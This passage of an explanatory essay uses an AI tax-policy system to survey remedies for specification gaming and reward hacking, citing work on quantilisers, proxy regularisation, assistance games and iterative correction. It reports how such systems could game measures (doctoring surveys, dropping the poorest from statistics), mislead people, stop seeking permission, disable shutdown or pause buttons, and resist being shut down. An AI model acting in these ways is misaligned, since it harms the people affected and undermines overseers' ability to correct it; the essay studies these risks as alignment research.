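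Leaving the richest person out of the survey lowers the Gini index most, but it reduces Sen's score to 18.8. Leaving out the poorest person raises Sen's score. If the survey missed the two poorest, the score would be 41.1, more than the 40 that perfect equality would give with the same total income. If a government replaced the Gini index with a welfare function, the poor people it wanted to help might therefore disappear from its statistics.

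One fix is to treat anyone the survey misses as having no income, which gives exclusion a Sen score of 20.4. But that requires a count of the population from a source the system can't influence.

The choice of score also settles how much redistribution there will be. In the economy with two workers and a flat tax, where people work less as the tax rises, each objective leads to a different rate:

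| Objective | Best tax | Poorer person | Richer person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | about 12% | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | about 28% | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| Lowest income only | 37.5% | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| Gini index only | close to 100% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Sen's score recommends no tax here, even though it sounds egalitarian, because the tax would shrink total income faster than it narrowed the gap. None of the first four rows is a malfunction, and a minister who wanted some redistribution but not too much would have to work through examples like this one to choose between them.

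Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that designers should make such choices openly, by using welfare functions with weights that a "social planner" sets. In their view, designers who avoid the choice still make one, because a model that maximises accuracy gives every correct prediction the same weight, however much the person gains from it. Their example is a school that trains a model to predict which students will benefit from extra help with a final exam. Maximising accuracy takes no account of how the benefits are spread, how much passing would matter to each student, or whether the chosen students will turn up.

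Rosenfeld and Xu also list the usual objections to welfare economics, including that it requires comparing well-being between people and that it needs a central planner. Another difficulty is that only the people affected know how much they would gain, and Rosenfeld and Xu expect them to exaggerate if that gets them more.

### Floors under incomes

A simpler approach keeps the inequality index and adds a hard limit, such as a rule that nobody's income may fall below 10. The policy could then no longer put everyone on 8, but it could still bring the index to 0 by putting everyone on 10.

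In the two-worker economy, suppose the poorer person must not end up with less than the 1 they started with. A system that minimises the index within this limit sets the tax at 75%. The poorer person still has exactly 1, and the richer person has gone from 9 to 1.50. The limit has prevented harm to the poorer person, but the optimiser has left them with nothing above it.

A floor works better alongside an objective that already values income, where it protects individuals from losses that other people's gains would offset in the total. It still has to be at the right level and cover the right things. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) remark in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints simply shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints and their weights.

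### Maximising what people are able to do

Income is only a proxy for welfare, so even a perfect way of scoring incomes would not include the harm from closing a hospital. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective based on how many different goals each person could achieve, which can be used without knowing which goals people actually have.

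For each possible goal, the system estimates the probability V that the person could achieve it. It raises each probability to a power ζ and adds up the results to get X. The base-2 logarithm of X is the person's power in bits, so somebody who can reliably achieve any one of eight goals has 3 bits. Setting ζ above 1 favours reliability. With ζ at 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives 0 bits.

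The system adds up 1/X over everyone and tries to minimise the sum. For a fixed group of people at a given moment, this ranks situations just as Atkinson's formula does with an aversion of 2, with options in place of income. Any loss of power lowers the overall score, so the system has no incentive to level down. The formula also discourages taking away a person's last choice, because going from two options to one adds 0.5 to the sum, and no gain to somebody else who already has two options can subtract more than that.

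This objective would give a tax system a reason to keep hospitals open even if nobody had mentioned them, because ill people can achieve fewer of their goals. That depends on an accurate model of the world, and Heitzig and Potham worry that a faulty one could produce "wishful thinking". Leaving someone off the list of people also improves the score, because it removes a term from the sum. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that who counts as a person could become an issue in very large settings.

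In their small experiment, a robot shared a grid with one simulated human, whose way was blocked by a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move aside, without being told where the human wanted to go. With only one human, the experiment could not test how the objective handles inequality.

Their analysis of other situations found less desirable incentives. The system might mislead people about each other's likely behaviour if false beliefs helped them coordinate. It might also disable a button that would destroy it, and perhaps a pause button if it judged its own help valuable enough. They call for thorough independent attempts to break the approach. Because the formula may omit some aspects of power, they also make the system more likely to choose higher-scoring actions instead of having it always choose the highest-scoring one.

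### Drawing from the better ordinary actions

Limiting how hard a system optimises is a separate remedy. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, which picks at random from the ordinary actions that score best on its objective.

The designer supplies a base distribution, which gives each action the probability it would have in ordinary practice. The quantiliser ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction q, and draws one at random in proportion to the base probabilities. The formal definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the base probability of each action above the cut-off by q and splits the remaining probability among actions tied at the cut-off. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

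If ordinary behaviour causes an expected harm of c, and no action's harm is below zero, a quantiliser causes an expected harm of at most c/q. This limit holds even for harms nobody thought to measure.

Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary budgets, all equally likely. One would ruin the country while cutting the Gini index by 0.40. The others would cut it by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 0.10.

| How the system chooses | Typical cut in the index | Chance of ruin |
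|---|---|---|
| At random from all budgets | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| From the best tenth | 0.095 | 1% |
| From the best hundredth | 0.0995 | 10% |
| The best budget | 0.40 | 100% |

Moving from the best tenth to the best hundredth typically gains less than 0.005 on the index, but makes ruin ten times as likely. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple from a large heap that contains a rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, but a determined search for extremes might turn up only bad apples.

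The protection weakens when the choice is repeated. A system that draws from the best tenth every year for ten years has nearly a 10% chance of choosing the ruinous budget at least once.

It also depends on ordinary behaviour being mostly harmless. If 50 of the 1,000 budgets involved doctoring the survey, and these produced the lowest recorded inequality, they would make up half of the best 100. The English hospitals that moved patients on to deferred lists show that manipulating a measure can be ordinary practice. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where trustworthy distributions would come from.

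Somebody also has to choose the cut-off. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) takes the threshold for a related agent as given, and its open questions include when an agent could adjust the threshold itself.

According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), weaker optimisation would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard, because it restricts a system's good plans as well as its bad ones. In the budget example, the system would never choose a new transfer scheme, even one better than all 1,000 existing budgets, because no government had tried it.

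The same work describes a narrower restriction, limiting how far ahead the system plans. Later outcomes then don't affect training, and human approval of each step can supply some of the missing foresight. It reports that Farquhar and colleagues used this combination to avoid cheating that took several steps to set up. A tax system trained this way would gain nothing from cutting the statistical office's budget now to exploit a worse survey in three years. It could still gain from tricks that work within the year, such as letting company owners delay taking out their profits, unless the people approving its plans noticed.

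### Staying close to a trusted policy

A system can also search freely for a high score, with a penalty for every departure from a policy that people already trust. Laidlaw and colleagues worked out when this is safe. They call a measure a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under the trusted policy. Optimising the proxy counts as reward hacking if the resulting policy has a lower true reward than the trusted one.

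In their traffic example, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times because the two are correlated when people drive normally. But a system that maximised average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which let cars on the motorway move faster while those on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and measure gains in standard deviations under the trusted policy. Their Theorem 5.1 then says that

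true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

where χ² measures departure from the trusted policy. It grows quickly when the system spends time in situations that are rare under that policy. The theorem doesn't cover a system that reaches situations the trusted policy never reaches at all.

For a quantiliser, χ² is 1/q − 1, so it is 9 when the system draws from the best tenth of the 1,000 budgets. This raises the proxy by about 1.55 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.9, the square root is 1.31, and true value must rise by at least a quarter of a standard deviation on average. If the correlation is 0.8, the square root is 1.8 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem also guarantees nothing at either correlation if the system draws from the best hundredth.

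A finance ministry would have to estimate the correlation from past budgets. If one budget in every 1,000 is ruinous, a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none, so the estimate would probably be too high.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five settings. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

| Setting | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with a limit | Trained on true reward |
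|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every case, optimising the proxy alone did worse than the trusted policy, and adding the limit did better. But these figures use the strength of limit that worked best on the true reward, and a designer who can't measure that reward can't choose the strength this way.

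The insulin test shows why the limit should apply to the situations a system reaches as well as to its actions. The proxy objective in that test rewarded saving money. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked much like the trusted one, but the small differences added up and left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A tax system that cut hospital budgets by 1% a year could do similar damage even if each budget looked normal.

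The pandemic simulation is closest to the tax case, because its proxy left out the political damage from restrictions. The limit prevented the disaster but allowed only about a tenth of the possible improvement. Like an impact penalty, it keeps the system close to existing practice.

### Treating the instruction as evidence

The remedies so far take the stated objective as fixed. Laidlaw and colleagues describe other proposals, including inverse reward design, that infer the true reward from the stated one and its context.

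The system starts with several candidates for what the designer really wants. For each candidate, it estimates how likely the designer would have been to write this objective if that candidate were true, given the situations the designer had in mind. It then assigns more probability to the candidates that would have made the objective sensible.

Suppose the ministers were thinking only of ordinary budgets, where the choice is between doing nothing and something like the transfer. They might want a low Gini index, a high Sen score, or a higher income for the poorest person. All three goals favour the transfer, so "reduce inequality" would have been a natural instruction for any of them, and the system can't infer from it which goal the ministers have.

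The ministers did not have flattening in mind, and it is ideal by the index but bad by the other two candidate objectives. A cautious system would avoid any policy that is worse than the present by any plausible objective. It would therefore reject flattening and destruction, which both lower the Sen score, and accept the transfer, which improves all three measures.

This only works if the true objective, or something close to it, is among the candidates. If every candidate is a formula about incomes, the system will still close hospitals because none of the formulas penalises it. The method also needs a reasonably accurate account of what the designer intended, which designers seldom write down.

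An assistance game lets a machine learn from people while it acts. A person and the machine share one objective, but only the person knows what it is. Both know that the machine is uncertain, and the machine's best strategy is the one with the highest average reward over the objectives it considers possible.

A machine in this position often has a reason to ask permission. Suppose the tax system estimates an 80% chance that burning the money is worth 10 to the ministers and a 20% chance that it is worth −30. Burning the money without asking is worth 2 on average. If asking reduces the value by 1, asking first and burning only with permission is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, so the system asks. If it instead estimated a 99% chance of benefit, burning without asking would be worth 9.6 and asking first only 8.9. An overconfident system therefore stops consulting anyone, even though it may be wrong.

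Turner and colleagues' model, in which a person reveals the true objective later, is one such game. They compare it to a restaurant that prepares for a range of orders before opening because it doesn't know what the first customer will want. They also tested their gridworld agents on exactly opposite objectives. When the true objective penalised the side effect, the agent with an impact penalty scored 472 and 495 points more than an ordinary agent in the two games. When the true objective was the reverse, so caution was unnecessary, it scored only 2 and 20 points less.

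The idealised person in their model knows the true objective completely and can state it in a single message. A government that could do that would probably not have asked for a lower Gini index. They also say that the machine's initial uncertainty is itself hard to specify.

### Revising the target as conditions change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require the person only to replace the target at regular intervals or switch the machine off. Their first result, Proposition 3, is that switching the machine off immediately gives the best guaranteed outcome, because in the worst case they consider, the damage could come before the first review.

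They therefore assume the machine is efficient, meaning that it never wastes resources and sacrifices one attribute only to increase another. That is a large assumption in the inequality case, where burning money is the problem.

The person has to choose the right target for the moment. An attribute's sensitivity is the value of a small increase in it divided by the resources that increase uses. If the target consists of the most sensitive attributes, any efficient improvement in the target also improves true value, as long as the world stays close enough to where it started (Theorem 3).

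In the country with four attributes, raising an attribute from level s uses resources at a rate of 2s, so its sensitivity is 1/(2s). The lowest attribute is therefore the most sensitive. When equality is at 2 and output, health and freedom are at 5, equality is the right target. Once equality reaches 5, all four sensitivities are the same and the guarantee no longer holds.

Proposition 4 also requires the machine to make only small changes between reviews. If equality rises by 1 each year and the government reviews the system annually, it can stop the system at 5, where total value is 20. If equality rises by 7 in the first year, it is at 9 by the first review and total value is 16.5, below the 17 the country started with. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say this means the machine must not change the world too quickly for people to react. Real governments react slowly. Income statistics can take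 a year or more to appear, and a shortage of surgeons takes much longer.

These reviews can also stop before reaching the best state. In Proposition 5, the system reaches that state when the reviews are combined with a perfect version of the impact penalty. At each step, the system trades the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and holds everything else fixed. The table follows a country that starts with high output and low equality.

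| Step | Equality | Output | Health | Freedom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Trade output for equality | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4 | 4 | 19.7 |
| Trade output for health | 5.8 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 19.8 |
| Trade equality for freedom | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The first trade increases equality but the last reduces it, so a government with a fixed goal of lowering inequality would presumably resist the last trade, even though it improves the country.

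Neth objects that this method requires people to measure every attribute, and how much each one matters, in every state. If they could do that, they would have little need for a proxy. He prefers a looser version, which he calls "chill optimization", in which people pick the best available proxy, optimise it for a while, and stop if things seem to be getting worse.

That only requires knowing whether life is improving overall, but even this can be hard. Suppose equality rises by 1 a year and the government can't detect a fall in total value of less than 1. Value peaks at 20, slips to 19.9 and 19.4 over the next two years, and reaches 18.4 before anyone notices. Neth adds that the harm may be delayed, and that a natural disaster could make a good policy look bad. He still thinks the approach is plausible for public policy, though a government may have legal or institutional reasons to continue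 the policy.

All forms of correction require the system not to interfere with the reviewers or their statistics. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, but cautions that some of this resistance may be role-play.

### Who does the correcting

The examples so far have treated the ministers' wishes as the true objective. This conflates two kinds of alignment that *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society, taking account of everyone it affects.

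A minister facing an election might be pleased with a survey that missed the poorest households. A system that learned from the minister's approval to leave those households out would be directly aligned with the minister, whose corrections would make the problem worse. The reviewer needs to be somebody whose career doesn't depend on the reported inequality figure.

Asking everyone is harder than it sounds. Suppose three ministers vote on the options. The first wants to help the poor and distrusts great fortunes, so she ranks the transfer first, then destruction, then no change. The second dislikes interference, so he ranks no change first, then the transfer, then destruction. The third thinks the fortune corrupts politics but handouts are worse, so he ranks destruction first, then no change, then the transfer.

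By two votes to one, they prefer the transfer to destruction, destruction to no change, and no change to the transfer, so no option wins. Korinek and Balwit trace this problem to Condorcet in 1785. They note that Kenneth Arrow later proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a full social ranking avoids such difficulties, except letting one person dictate. They add that even a well-meaning altruist who claims to know what society wants becomes a dictator if that claim is wrong.

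Their answer is to settle for a partial ranking. People who disagree about many choices still agree about some, and a system is socially aligned if it never contradicts what they agree on. The case against flattening is the clearest, because all five people lose from it. The case against destruction is less clear, since two of the three ministers prefer it to no change. People often write down such partial agreement as rights, and a right to a minimum income could be one.

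Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less, and leave the remaining conflicts to political institutions. In the five-person country, the system could rule out flattening without consulting anyone, but it would need a human decision on the transfer. With these three ministers, that decision would depend on the order of the votes.
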